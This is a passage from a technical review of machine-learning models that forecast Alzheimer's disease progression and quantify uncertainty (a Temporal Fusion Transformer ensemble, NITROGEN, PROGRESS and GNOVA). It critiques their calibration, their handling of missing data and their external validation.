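The model is a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a type of neural network that forecasts from a series of measurements. It first gives the measurements weights that sum to 1, and an uninformative measurement can get a weight near zero. A recurrent network then processes the visits in order and updates a running memory at each one. Finally, an attention step takes a weighted average over the visits, so a visit two years ago can count for more than the latest one.

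Hariharan and colleagues trained the encoder to predict the diagnosis at the next visit. An ordinary classifier treats cognitively normal, MCI and dementia as unrelated categories. Theirs is *ordinal*: it computes a single severity score, g, and adds a different constant to it for each of two questions:

P(at least MCI) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g + b₀))
P(dementia) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g + b₁))

If g is 0, b₀ is 2 and b₁ is −2, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. The patient then has a 12% chance of being cognitively normal, a 76% chance of MCI and a 12% chance of dementia.

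The main measure of accuracy is *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the real diagnoses and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises a mistake of two stages four times as much as a mistake of one. Hariharan and colleagues write that ordinal training improved kappa in all three of the simpler kinds of model they tested. Their own results table shows the opposite:

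| Model | Kappa, ordinary training | Kappa, ordinal training |
|---|---|---|
| Small network using only the last visit | 0.886 | 0.877 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.894 | 0.879 |
| Transformer | 0.886 | 0.873 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | not reported | 0.897 |

They also credit ordinal training with eliminating forecasts that skip a stage, but the ordinary models in the table made no such forecasts. The differences in kappa are small. Besides a different output layer, the ordinal models had extra weight on dementia errors and extra copies of visits at which the diagnosis changed, and the table doesn't show which of these three changes made the results worse.

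The full history seems to add little. The small network with ordinal training separated MCI from dementia almost as well using only the last visit as the Temporal Fusion Transformer did using all of them (an area under the curve of 0.959 against 0.961). The paper also doesn't compare the new model with repeating the last diagnosis, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.79 in TADPOLE, over more than a year for many people. The new model's 0.883 is for the next visit only, and without the same baseline it is hard to say how much of that comes from predicting change rather than from diagnoses staying the same.

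### Several futures instead of an average

The *generator* uses the 64 numbers to simulate the future. Its output layer is a mixture density network, which Bishop (1994) introduced in *Mixture Density Networks*. He proposed it because a network trained on squared error learns the average outcome, and the average of several correct answers may not be correct. In one of his examples, a robot arm can reach the same point with its elbow up or down, but averaging the two sets of joint angles can leave the hand somewhere else.

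People with MCI pose a similar problem, since some stay stable for years and others decline quickly. A mixture density network describes the outcome y with several bell curves, called components:

p(y | x) = Σ πₖ N(y; μₖ, σₖ²)

Here πₖ is the probability of component k, and μₖ and σₖ are its mean and standard deviation. All three depend on the patient's inputs x. The network's raw outputs can be any numbers, so Bishop used a softmax to make the probabilities positive and sum to 1, and exponentials to keep the standard deviations above zero. Training minimises −ln p(y | x), the negative log-likelihood.

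Take an invented patient with MCI and three components for next year's CDR-SB:

| Component | Probability | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 60% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Slow decline | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Fast decline | 20% | 6 | 1.5 |

A network trained to minimize squared error would forecast the average, 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.0, although most such patients stay near 2 and a fifth end up around 6.

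The generator in Hariharan and colleagues' model also has three components. Based on the components' averages, the researchers interpret one as stability, one as active decline, and one as something in between. At the first forecast step, their probabilities are 63%, 22%, and 15%, respectively. The declining component has about three times the standard deviation of the other two.

A simulation then proceeds as follows:

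1. The generator combines the 64 numbers with the patient's latest measurements and diagnosis, and computes the three components.
2. It picks a component at random according to the probabilities, and draws values for the CDR-SB, orientation and hippocampal volume from that component.
3. It draws a diagnosis from a separate set of probabilities.
4. It treats the drawn values as the patient's new state and repeats the process, ten times in all.

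Five networks produce 40 simulations each, giving 200 values for any date. A 90% interval can run from about the 10th-lowest to the 10th-highest of these. During training, the generator received the patient's real previous values at each step, but in a forecast it continues from the values it has generated. An unlikely draw in the first year therefore affects the rest of the trajectory. This is realistic if the model is good, but a poor model's errors will compound.

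### Coverage and width

Hariharan and colleagues checked the intervals on the ADNI test set. They report the interval widths in "normalised units", presumably standard deviations of each measurement in the training data.

| Outcome | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Width at 6 months | Width at 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDR-SB | 94.1% | 2.65 | 1.49 | 3.82 |
| MMSE orientation | 96.5% | 2.74 | 1.95 | 3.41 |
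| Hippocampal volume | 89.4% | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.70 |

The TADPOLE entries and Mobeirek and Mao's networks mostly had far worse coverage than this. The orientation intervals are somewhat too wide. If the errors followed a bell curve, intervals about 22% narrower would still have had 90% coverage.

The intervals understandably widen with time, but the five-year widths are a problem. In a bell curve, the middle 90% of people span 3.29 standard deviations. The five-year interval for the CDR-SB is wider than that, at 3.82, so a forecast that ignored the patient's record and gave everyone the same range might be just as informative. This comparison is rough, because both clinical scores are skewed and five more years of disease would spread people out. The interval for hippocampal volume is much narrower, about half as wide as the range covering the middle 90% of people. Brain volume was also easier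 to forecast than cognition in TADPOLE.

The coverage figures are averages over all ten steps, so intervals that are too wide in the first year could offset ones that are too narrow in the fifth. Five-year outcomes are also available only for people who were still attending, and the generator has no state for death.

### Conversion after two years

In the simulations, test patients with MCI developed dementia after a median of 2.0 years. Hariharan and colleagues compare this with the 3 to 5 years usually given for ADNI and conclude that the generator's simulated patients probably develop dementia too soon.

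They blame the way they built the training examples. A participant with five visits provides four examples, each pairing the visits so far with the next one. People who stay in the study longest provide the most examples, including many from around or after the time they developed dementia. The training data therefore contain too many examples of imminent conversion. They suggest giving early and late visits more equal weight, but have not tried it.

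That may be part of the explanation, but the length of the steps could matter more. The generator treats every step as six months, but Hariharan and colleagues note that ADNI visits are six to twelve months apart, and Hüppi and colleagues found an average gap of 1.05 years. The description of the method doesn't mention placing the visits on a six-month grid. If the generator learned the change from one visit to the next, four steps would represent about four years of real time, which is in the middle of the expected range. The coverage check would miss this error if it also matched forecasts to outcomes visit by visit.

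It is also unclear which simulations the median of 2.0 years covers. In *Explainable Machine Learning with Pairwise Interactions for Predicting Conversion* (2023), Cai, Hu and colleagues followed 1,042 ADNI participants with MCI. The share with Alzheimer's dementia was 12% within one year, 27% within two, 32% within three, 36% within four and 38% within five. If the median covers all simulations, half of the simulated patients have dementia after two years, nearly twice the real share of 27%. If it covers only the simulations that reach dementia within five years, the comparable median is about 1.5 years, among the participants who developed dementia within five years, and the generator would simulate dementia slightly too late.

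The model's diagnosis probabilities seem too pessimistic. Among people with a predicted 20–30% chance of remaining cognitively normal, a far higher share did. Hariharan and colleagues attribute this mostly to the extra copies of visits with a change in diagnosis that they included in the training data. They accepted poorer calibration to make the model more sensitive to conversion.

### The rule against recovery

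The generator assigns zero probability to any improvement in diagnosis. Someone with MCI can stay there or develop dementia, but can never return to normal cognition. The generator also rules out a direct jump from normal cognition to dementia. Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated diagnoses never improve because of this rule, not because of anything the model learned.

Recovery from MCI is common in some groups. *Short-term and long-term reversion rates to normal cognition and their contributing factors* reports that 31.3% of people with MCI in the Japanese town of Hisayama had normal cognition five years later. Over 92% of the town's older residents took part in the surveys. *The Clinical Course of Early and Late Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2022) followed patients at a memory clinic in Taipei. About a third of those with early MCI had returned to normal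 after a year, compared with about 6% of those with late MCI, whose memory was worse at the start.

The early-MCI patients who recovered did about as well afterwards as people who had never had MCI. This counts against defending the rule on the grounds that people who recover only had a bad day at the first test and will decline anyway. That defence seems partly true for late MCI, since the few who recovered still had a higher risk of later decline. ADNI also includes people who recovered, and *Intrinsic Brain Activity Alterations in Patients With Mild Cognitive Impairment-to-Normal Reversion* studied 32 of its participants.

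The rule would also make the training loss infinite whenever a patient recovers, because the loss includes −ln of the probability given to the diagnosis that actually followed, and the rule sets that probability to zero for a recovery. Hariharan and colleagues must have dropped or altered these cases, but they don't say how. They say they will return to the subject in their discussion, but they don't. Because of the rule, the 200 trajectories generated for a patient with early MCI never include recovery, which is one of the most likely outcomes.

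### Splitting the variance

Hariharan and colleagues want to distinguish patients whose disease is hard to predict from those for whom the model has too little information. Patients in the first group might need closer monitoring, while those in the second might need a specialist's judgement instead of the model's forecast.

The split uses the *law of total variance*, which also lies behind the ensemble formula of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. If network m forecasts a mean μₘ and a variance vₘ, its average squared outcome is therefore vₘ + μₘ². Averaging this over M networks and subtracting the square of the overall mean, μ*, gives

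total variance = (1/M) Σ vₘ + [(1/M) Σ μₘ² − μ*²]

The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the bracketed expression estimates epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much the networks disagree.

With a mixture, vₘ itself has two parts. For the invented patient above, they are

within components: 0.6 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 1.5² = 0.65
between components: 0.6 × (2 − 3)² + 0.2 × (3 − 3)² + 0.2 × (6 − 3)² = 2.40

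so vₘ is 3.05. Suppose all five networks have this variance, but their means are 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0. The variance of the means is 0.50 and the total is 3.55. The epistemic share is 0.50 / 3.55 = 14%.

Researchers disagree about whether the 2.40 is aleatoric or epistemic. Hariharan and colleagues count it as aleatoric. In *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling* (2017), Choi, Lee and colleagues count the same term as epistemic, which would make 79% of the uncertainty in a single network's forecast for this patient epistemic. This conflicts with their own example of a driver behind another car who can reasonably steer left or right. They describe the example as high aleatoric uncertainty, but the two options would be separate components, so their method would count the difference between them as epistemic. If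 patients like this one do split into stable and declining groups, more data would only confirm the split, so aleatoric is the better label.

### What the epistemic figure contains

Unlike the calculation above, the published formula takes the variance of all 200 simulated values at a given step and subtracts the average mixture variance at that step. The result still includes the spread caused by random draws at earlier steps.

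If the five networks were identical and each step added a random change with a variance of 1, the simulated values would have a variance of 10 after ten steps. Subtracting the last step's variance of 1 would leave an "epistemic" variance of 9, even though the networks would not differ. Comparing the average of each network's 40 simulations would avoid most of this error. Its effect on the results is hard to judge. The reported epistemic share for the CDR-SB is only 10.3%, so either the one-step variance grew steeply along the simulations or the calculation differed slightly from the formula.

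There is a second oddity in the figures for the CDR-SB by diagnosis:

| Diagnosis at the time of forecast | Records | Epistemic share | Epistemic SD | Aleatoric SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | 333 | 7.1% | 0.123 | 0.583 |
| MCI | 420 | 26.7% | 0.600 | 0.901 |
| Dementia | 121 | 35.5% | 0.959 | 1.285 |
| Weighted average of these rows | 874 | 20.5% | 0.468 | 0.833 |
| Overall figure in the paper | | 10.3% | 0.275 | 0.913 |

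The diagnosis groups should average to the overall figure, but their average epistemic SD is 0.468, which is 70% higher. Hariharan and colleagues also divide the forecasts into four patterns, from stable to rapid progression. The highest epistemic SD for any pattern is 0.415, so the forecasts as a whole could not average 0.468. The error is probably in the table by diagnosis, which may come from a different version of the ensemble, though its caption lists the same version.

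Hariharan and colleagues attribute the high epistemic share in MCI to limited training data for that group. But MCI is the largest group in the table, and the split kept the baseline proportions the same in the training set. A simpler explanation is that outcomes vary more among people with MCI, and the epistemic estimate includes some of that variation.

Such mixing is common. In tests on image classification, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between the two estimates, so they gave nearly the same information. In a study of pulse signals, *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that some correlation is unavoidable because the noisiest cases are also rarer in training data. In the Alzheimer's model, both estimates rise from normal cognition to MCI to dementia, so a high epistemic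 value may mostly mean that the patient is more ill.

### How the networks came to disagree

The epistemic estimate depends on how the five networks differ. Hariharan and colleagues compared four ways of training them and chose to train each network on a different random resample of the patients. There is a good argument for this choice, although Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found that resampling makes forecasts worse. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position* that differences between networks that vary only in their random starting weights reflect variation in the training procedure, but not how much the forecast would change with a different sample of patients. Resampling captures some of the variation due to the patient sample.

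Hariharan and colleagues give weaker reasons for preferring resampling. It made the encoders' 64 numbers least alike, and it gave the highest epistemic share for two of the three measurements. But two networks can store the same information in different arrangements, so dissimilar numbers need not mean dissimilar forecasts. A higher epistemic share isn't evidence of a more accurate share either. They also measured the similarity on the test patients, whose data should not have been used to choose the method.

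Disagreement between the networks would not reveal an error that all five share, however the ensemble was chosen. Jiménez and colleagues showed this on artificial data. In a region with almost no noise, where the true curve was hard to learn, their networks all missed the curve in a similar way, so their disagreement stayed low and the error showed up as aleatoric uncertainty. The rule against recovery is an error of this kind. Many patients recover, but all five networks give recovery a probability of zero, so they don't disagree about it.

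### The test on OASIS-3

Hariharan and colleagues then applied the model, without retraining, to 300 randomly chosen participants from OASIS-3. It predicted the next diagnosis much less well than in ADNI:

| Accuracy of next-visit diagnosis | ADNI | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.897 | 0.731 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.883 | 0.749 |
| Area under the curve, all diagnoses | 0.969 | 0.881 |
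| Area under the curve, MCI against dementia | 0.961 | 0.803 |

The fall from 0.961 to 0.803, which looks the most serious, may be based on very few people. Only 12 of the 662 OASIS-3 participants that Hüppi and colleagues selected had MCI at baseline. A sample of 300 with the same mix would include about five.

These results are all for diagnosis. Hariharan and colleagues report no interval coverage on OASIS-3, so the coverage figures of 94.1%, 96.5% and 89.4% apply only to ADNI. They could not have measured coverage for MMSE orientation, because OASIS-3 records only the total MMSE score. But OASIS-3 does include CDR-SB and hippocampal volume, and measuring coverage for these in a new cohort would have been the most useful test in the study.

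They do report the stated uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty was 1.34 times as high as in ADNI for the CDR-SB, 1.21 times for orientation and 1.47 times for hippocampal volume. Aleatoric uncertainty hardly changed, at 1.06, 0.98 and 1.09 times the ADNI values. This is the pattern one would hope for, because the networks should disagree more about patients from a new cohort, while the natural variation in the disease should stay about the same.

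The missing inputs make the result hard to interpret. OASIS-3 has no ADAS-Cog and no MMSE subscores, so Hariharan and colleagues gave every participant the ADNI average for all six of the model's cognitive test inputs, although many people in ADNI were impaired. Some of this was avoidable, because a person with a total MMSE score of 30 must have full marks on every subscore, and OASIS-3 participants in Hüppi's selection averaged 28.3.

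Hariharan and colleagues argue that the averages make the rise in epistemic uncertainty a conservative estimate, since the networks' predictions differ less when inputs never vary. But part of the rise could come from the averages instead of the new patients. The averages give someone with severe dementia an average ADAS-Cog score, a combination that rarely or never occurs in ADNI, and networks' predictions tend to differ more on unfamiliar combinations. Replacing the same six inputs with averages in the ADNI test set would show how much of the rise, and how much of the loss in accuracy, comes from the missing tests.

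### Referring the most uncertain patients

On OASIS-3, the 30% of records with the highest epistemic uncertainty contained about 61% of the diagnoses the model forecast incorrectly. Hariharan and colleagues propose sending high-uncertainty cases to a specialist.

The paper doesn't report the number of errors, but suppose that 75 of 300 forecasts were wrong. The rule would refer 90 patients, of whom about 46 (51%) would have a wrong forecast. Among the 210 patients it did not refer, about 29 (14%) would have a wrong forecast. That is better than referring 90 patients at random, which would catch about 23 errors, but it still leaves almost two-fifths of the errors among patients whose forecasts look safe.

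A clinic would also need to fix its cut-off before seeing patients, whereas the 30% here is a share of the OASIS-3 sample. A cut-off chosen on ADNI would lead to more referrals in OASIS-3, where uncertainty was higher, so the workload could be quite different from what the clinic had planned for.

A simpler rule, without five networks, might work as well. Diagnoses are hardest to predict for people near the border between two stages, so one could refer everyone whose most likely diagnosis has a low probability, or everyone with a CDR rating between normal and mild dementia. Hariharan and colleagues do not compare their rule with any alternative, and since their epistemic figure rises with severity, it may select mostly the same people.

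The signal also comes from the generator's simulations, while the errors are in the encoder's diagnosis for the next visit. The signal's correlation of 0.34 with these errors is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a high value indicates a bad five-year forecast, or that a low value indicates a reliable interval for the CDR-SB.

Other evidence on whether such warnings carry over to new cohorts is mixed. *Longitudinal Dense-to-Sparse Forecasting* trained a model to forecast cortical thickness in one Alzheimer's cohort, then used its uncertainty to rank people in another by their risk of conversion. Variability from the patients' own measurements still predicted conversion in the new cohort, but variability from small changes to the network's weights, which is closer to what an ensemble measures, did not. This does not contradict the OASIS-3 result, because ranking patients by risk is a different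 task from finding wrong forecasts. It does make a single sample of 300 people, with six inputs missing, a weak basis for a referral rule.

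## Forecasts from incomplete records

Hariharan and colleagues had to give every OASIS-3 participant the same made-up test scores because the real ones did not exist. Clinical records are often missing data too. *Privileged On-Policy Distillation for Calibrated Alzheimer's Diagnosis With Missing Modalities* (Nguyen, Chung and colleagues, 2026) lists the main reasons: MRI is expensive and not available everywhere, a spinal-fluid test requires a needle in the lower back, and each clinic orders tests by its own protocol. A record therefore tends to lack a whole type of data, such as every scan measurement, not just a few scattered values.

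The effect of missing data depends on why they are missing. If a laboratory loses samples by accident, the patients without results resemble everyone else. But *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* (2026) gives the example of ADNI patients with advanced dementia who have no brain scan. Filling those gaps with the average scan would make these patients look healthier than they are.

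### How a filled gap makes a forecast too confident

Most prediction models need a number for every input, so researchers fill gaps by imputation, using values such as the group average, the patient's last recorded value, or an estimate from the patient's other measurements. Each method gives a single value, and the model then treats this guess like a measurement. The guess can be poor, since Nguyen and colleagues show that people with very similar clinical records can have very different MRI scans.

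Suppose a model forecasts MMSE scores two years ahead, and each extra standard deviation of tau in the spinal fluid lowers the forecast by 2 points. When tau is known, scores vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 2 points. One patient has had no spinal-fluid test, and her other measurements predict her tau only to within 0.75 standard deviations. That adds an uncertainty of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 points, and the variances add:

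standard deviation = √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points

One patient has no tau measurement, so her value is imputed. Her 90% interval should extend 4.1 points either side of the forecast. A model that treats the imputed value as a measurement gives ±3.3 points, which would contain only 81% of such patients' scores.

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, derive the general formula for a linear model. If β is the effect of the missing measurement, v is its variance given everything else in the record, and σ² is the remaining noise, then

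width of the 90% interval = 2 × 1.645 × √(β²v + σ²)

A missing test therefore adds little width if it hardly affects the outcome or if the other measurements already predict its result.

Average coverage can hide differences between patients with and without missing results. If 70% of patients have no tau result and the model gives every patient an interval of ±3.9 points, overall coverage is 90%, but it is 88% for patients without the test and 95% for those with it. The gap can be much larger. In a simulation with three inputs, Zaffran and colleagues found coverage far below 90% when the most important input was missing, and even lower when a second was also missing.

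One remedy is to add indicators of which inputs are missing, so that the model can learn wider intervals for patients with incomplete records. This requires enough training patients with each pattern of gaps, and ten inputs have 1,023 possible patterns, not counting an empty record. When Zaffran and colleagues tried this with ten inputs, coverage for the worst pattern stayed below 90% even with large samples.

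*Multiple imputation* instead fills each gap several times with different plausible values. For the patient above, five plausible tau levels might give forecasts of 22.8, 24.1, 25.0, 25.9 and 27.2. The forecasts' variance is about 2.3, and adding the noise variance of 4 gives a standard deviation of 2.5 points, as before.

### NITROGEN: skipping what is missing

Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026) avoid imputation in *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*. Their model, NITROGEN, uses age, sex, education, APOE ε4, amyloid and tau in spinal fluid, and the thickness of the cortex in many regions. They trained it on ADNI, where about 70% of the 7,858 records had no spinal-fluid results, and split the data by person.

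NITROGEN is a *transformer*, a neural network that uses attention to combine its inputs. For each measurement, it scores how relevant the others are, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average. If cortical thickness and APOE each score 1 and tau scores 2, their weights are 21%, 21% and 58%. If tau is missing, the network masks it by adding minus infinity to its score. Tau's weight becomes exactly zero, and the other two get 50% each. A second mask removes the output for the missing measurement.

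The calculation uses no invented values, but the remaining weights still sum to 1, so skipping a measurement does not in itself make the model less confident. The model has to learn from the training data to be less confident when records are sparse.

NITROGEN also uses attention between patients, so when one patient's record has gaps, the model can use information from similar patients in the same batch. A patient's result can therefore depend on who else is in the batch, so a clinic that sees one patient at a time would need a fixed comparison group.

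Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues tested the model, without retraining it, on OASIS-3 and on AIBL, an Australian cohort. The model estimates a person's current diagnosis and scores from data collected around the same time, and does not forecast future ones.

| NITROGEN's results | ADNI | AIBL | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's against normal cognition (area under the curve) | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.710 |
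| Current MMSE: mean absolute error (points) | 2.00 | 1.73 | 3.00 |
| Current MMSE: R² | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.74 |
| Current MMSE: correlation | 0.621 | 0.664 | 0.245 |
| Current CDR-SB: correlation | 0.641 | 0.603 (global CDR) | 0.255 (global CDR) |

The ADNI and AIBL results are respectable for a model that isn't given cognitive test results. For comparison, the best DREAM team had a correlation of 0.57 when estimating current MMSE scores from MRI. On ADNI, NITROGEN's mean absolute error for the CDR-SB was 1.30 points. In the other two cohorts, the researchers compared its CDR-SB estimates with the global CDR, a single rating from 0 to 3, so only the correlations are very informative there.

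On OASIS-3, the model's squared errors for the MMSE were 2.7 times as large as those from guessing the cohort's average for everyone. Missing data probably isn't the main reason, because the model did well on AIBL, which had no spinal-fluid data either and was also missing education data. Differences between the people in ADNI and OASIS-3 are a more likely cause.

### NITROGEN's calibration

The "calibrated uncertainty quantification" in the paper's title applies only to diagnoses. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues trained the MMSE and CDR-SB estimates on squared error, so these have no intervals. For diagnoses, they report that NITROGEN had the lowest calibration error of the models they compared on OASIS-3, although every model was worse calibrated there than on ADNI.

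NITROGEN had the lowest error, but that error was still large. It detected 75% of the Alzheimer's cases in OASIS-3 but also diagnosed Alzheimer's in 48% of the healthy records. Because the dataset had 398 Alzheimer's records and 2,228 healthy ones, only about 22% of the model's Alzheimer's diagnoses were correct. The model diagnoses Alzheimer's when its predicted probability is above 50%, so at least half of these diagnoses should have been correct if the probabilities were calibrated.

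### Raising uncertainty for a missing test

Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues also propose a correction that depends on which type of data is missing. They start from the entropy of the predicted probability p, which is 0 for a certain diagnosis and 1 for an even chance:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

They then measure the importance of each data type by shuffling its values between patients and recording how much the predictions change. The importances I sum to 1 over all data types, and the adjusted uncertainty is

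H × (1 + 0.4 × the sum of I over the missing types)

If the result exceeds 0.9, the model withholds its diagnosis. Without the adjustment, this happens when the probability is between 32% and 68%.

The adjustment raised the average uncertainty in ADNI only slightly, by 4%, from 0.428 to 0.446. If about 70% of the ADNI records lacked spinal-fluid results, uncertainty rose by about 6% for each of those records. A diagnosis with a probability of 90% would then count as if its probability were 89%.

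| ADNI validation records | Diagnoses given | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 882 | 86.2% |
| Threshold on the original uncertainty | 774 | 89.3% |
| Threshold on the adjusted uncertainty | 756 | 90.0% |

The adjustment withheld 18 more diagnoses, of which 11 were right and 7 were wrong. By the same rough calculation, their probabilities were around 70%, so even a calibrated model would be expected to get five or six of the 18 wrong. Lowering the threshold for everyone might have worked just as well. The paper does not include the comparison that would settle this, in which both methods withhold the same number of diagnoses. The researchers also chose the factor of 0.4 on the same 882 records.

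The formula has two further weaknesses. It multiplies the original uncertainty, so an overconfident diagnosis stays overconfident. It could never lower a probability of 99% below about 98.5%, however much data was missing. It also averages importance over the measurements within each data type, so a scan with many moderately useful measurements can count for less than a single gene. APOE ε4 was the most important single input, so a missing APOE test could raise the uncertainty more than a missing scan.

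Yet the scan clearly matters. When the researchers removed all of its measurements except those of one region of the temporal lobe, the area under the curve on ADNI fell from 0.91 to 0.77. When they removed all the other data as well, NITROGEN classified everybody as having Alzheimer's. Only 43% of its training records were Alzheimer's cases, so a model with almost no information should have given "normal" a slightly higher probability.

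The adjustment was tried only on ADNI. No participant in OASIS-3 or AIBL has spinal-fluid results, so the adjustment would raise the uncertainty of almost every forecast there by the same percentage and hardly change which forecasts are the most uncertain.

### PROGRESS: one spinal-fluid sample

Moayedikia and colleagues took the opposite approach with PROGRESS, the model that predicts the starting level, slope and acceleration of a person's CDR-SB curve. They wanted a forecast at the first appointment, so the model requires a spinal-fluid sample but no record of earlier visits. The data came from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center, which collects records from American research clinics, and covered 1,957 people. Of these, 1,620 had the three or more visits needed to fit a curve.

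The method combines likelihood training with Monte Carlo dropout. To calibrate the prediction intervals, it also adds a penalty during training whenever the share of outcomes inside them differs from 95%.

The penalty contains an apparent mistake. It counts outcomes within 1.645 standard deviations of the forecast, which is the range for a 90% interval, but aims for 95%. A network that met this target would have standard deviations about 19% too large, and its 95% intervals would contain 98% of outcomes. PROGRESS had that coverage for the starting level and the acceleration, though not for the slope, so the mistake might explain those two results. (As printed, the penalty is a simple count, which ordinary training methods can't optimise directly, so the researchers may have used a smoother version.)

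Coverage stayed near 95% in tests that held out one clinic at a time, even though R² for the starting level ranged from 0.03 to 0.62 across clinics. Encouragingly, the intervals remained well calibrated at clinics where the forecasts were poor. For the starting level, coverage was 93.8% among people with less education and 96.1% among those with more.

But the starting level is essentially the person's current CDR-SB, which a clinician can rate at the same appointment. A linear regression that included the first MMSE and CDR-SB scores predicted the starting level with an R² of 0.80, compared with 0.39 for PROGRESS. A family would care more about the slope, which PROGRESS can barely predict.

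A second network ranks people by how soon they are likely to develop dementia. Among test patients, 43% of the third with the highest predicted risk developed dementia during follow-up, compared with 6% of the lowest third. This ranking looks more useful than the predicted slopes, but it was no better than an existing neural network's once the researchers repeated the comparison over 25 splits of the data.

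About 15% of the spinal-fluid values were missing. Moayedikia and colleagues filled them using the other markers, for example

phosphorylated tau = α × total tau + β / amyloid + error

They fitted α and β separately for groups of patients with the same pattern of normal and abnormal markers. But phosphorylated tau is one of those markers, so it is unclear how they grouped patients whose phosphorylated tau value was missing. The network also has no input that marks a value as imputed, so two patients with the same values get the same interval even if one patient's values were all measured and one of the other's was imputed.

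### GNOVA: routine data without scans

*Reconstructing and forecasting disease trajectories of patients with Alzheimer's disease* (Das, Chatterjee and Roy, 2026) presents GNOVA, which is designed for clinics without scanners or spinal-fluid tests. It uses age, sex, education, body mass index, blood pressure status, diagnosis, APOE ε4 status and earlier MMSE and CDR-SB scores. The paper describes these data as routine, although many clinics do not test for APOE. Removing APOE status raised the average MMSE error only from 2.27 to 2.39 points, so a clinic could probably do without the test.

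A recurrent network first summarises the earlier scores. GNOVA then describes the patient's hidden state, z, with a probability distribution instead of a single value, and a second network learns how fast z changes:

dz/dt = f(z, t)

Solving this equation gives a continuous curve, from which GNOVA can estimate a score and its variance at any date, including dates before the first recorded visit. This is useful for patients who attend irregularly. However, because the curve is smooth, sudden deterioration is difficult to predict.

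Das and colleagues used data from 1,727 ADNI participants and reported average errors of 2.28 points for the MMSE and 1.35 for the CDR-SB. The table shows forecasts based on the first visit and a second visit a year later.

| Years after first visit | MMSE: mean absolute error | MMSE: coverage of 95% intervals | CDR-SB: mean absolute error | CDR-SB: coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
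| 2 | 1.76 | 89% | 0.88 | 92% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 90% | 1.15 | 89% |
| 7 | 2.40 | 77% | 1.74 | 81% |
| 8 | 2.45 | 78% | 1.72 | 86% |
| 9 | 3.17 | 62% | 2.21 | 81% |
| 10 | 2.81 | 56% | 2.15 | 82% |

Das and colleagues describe the CDR-SB intervals as well calibrated because coverage was always above 80%. But a 95% interval should miss one outcome in 20, and these missed about one in five or six from year 7 onwards. The MMSE intervals missed almost half the scores at year 10, which Das and colleagues acknowledge as a serious limitation.

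The results for years 8 to 10 may overstate the model's accuracy. The researchers trained the model on visits up to year 7 and kept later visits for testing. But the 195, 133 and 113 people tested at years 8, 9 and 10 are all the participants with data for those years, so earlier visits by most of them must have been in the training set.

It is odd that the intervals are too narrow. The printed training loss for the MMSE includes

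½ × (error² / σ² + 0.164 × ln σ²)

The loss gives a weight of 0.164 to the term that penalizes large variance, whereas an ordinary likelihood gives it a weight of 1. With the smaller weight, the loss is lowest when σ is about 2.5 times the typical error, so the intervals should contain nearly every score. They did not, so either the network overfitted badly or the reported intervals left out some of the variance.

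GNOVA fills gaps in the background data with the patient's last recorded value. A diagnosis of MCI can therefore stay in the record after the patient has developed dementia, and it carries no extra uncertainty. For missing visits, GNOVA enters a score of zero, which is also the best possible score on the CDR-SB and the worst on the MMSE. The published description mentions no input that distinguishes a missing visit from a real score of zero.

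Das and colleagues did not test GNOVA outside ADNI, and they call external validation their highest priority.

### What each model gives up

| | NITROGEN | PROGRESS | GNOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts | Current diagnosis, MMSE and CDR-SB | CDR-SB curve | MMSE and CDR-SB up to 10 years ahead |
| Can do without | Any missing input | Earlier visits | Scans and spinal fluid |
| Treatment of gaps | Skips them | Fills them from other markers | Carries the last value forward |
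| Stated uncertainty | Diagnosis only | Intervals for the fitted curve | Intervals for the scores |
| Tested on new patients from | AIBL and OASIS-3 | Held-out clinics in the same network | ADNI only |

GNOVA seems to lose little accuracy by leaving out scans. With two visits, its two-year error of 1.76 MMSE points is close to the 1.84 to 1.92 that Das and colleagues list for models with MRI, though the patients differ. With only the first visit, its error is 2.12 points, almost the same as the 2.11 of Gadd and colleagues' Gaussian-process mixture, which used similar data. But the mixture's 95% intervals had 94.8% coverage, so the lack of scans does not explain GNOVA's poor coverage.

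PROGRESS loses more accuracy by not using earlier visits, since its slopes are such weak predictors for individuals. NITROGEN loses little accuracy within ADNI. LightGBM, a decision-tree method that also accepts missing values, had a slightly higher area under the curve than NITROGEN in all three cohorts (0.935, 0.916 and 0.719).

None of the three studies shows that uncertainty grows enough when information is missing. NITROGEN's uncertainty increases, but only for diagnoses and only very slightly. PROGRESS cannot widen an interval to account for an imputed value. GNOVA's average CDR-SB error at year 7 falls from 2.13 points with one earlier visit to 1.20 with six, so its intervals should be much wider for patients with only one. Das and colleagues report coverage only for forecasts from two visits, so it is unclear whether the intervals widen as they should. All three groups could test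 whether their uncertainty grows enough by hiding data from patients with complete records and measuring coverage again.

### Matching the uncertainty to the gap

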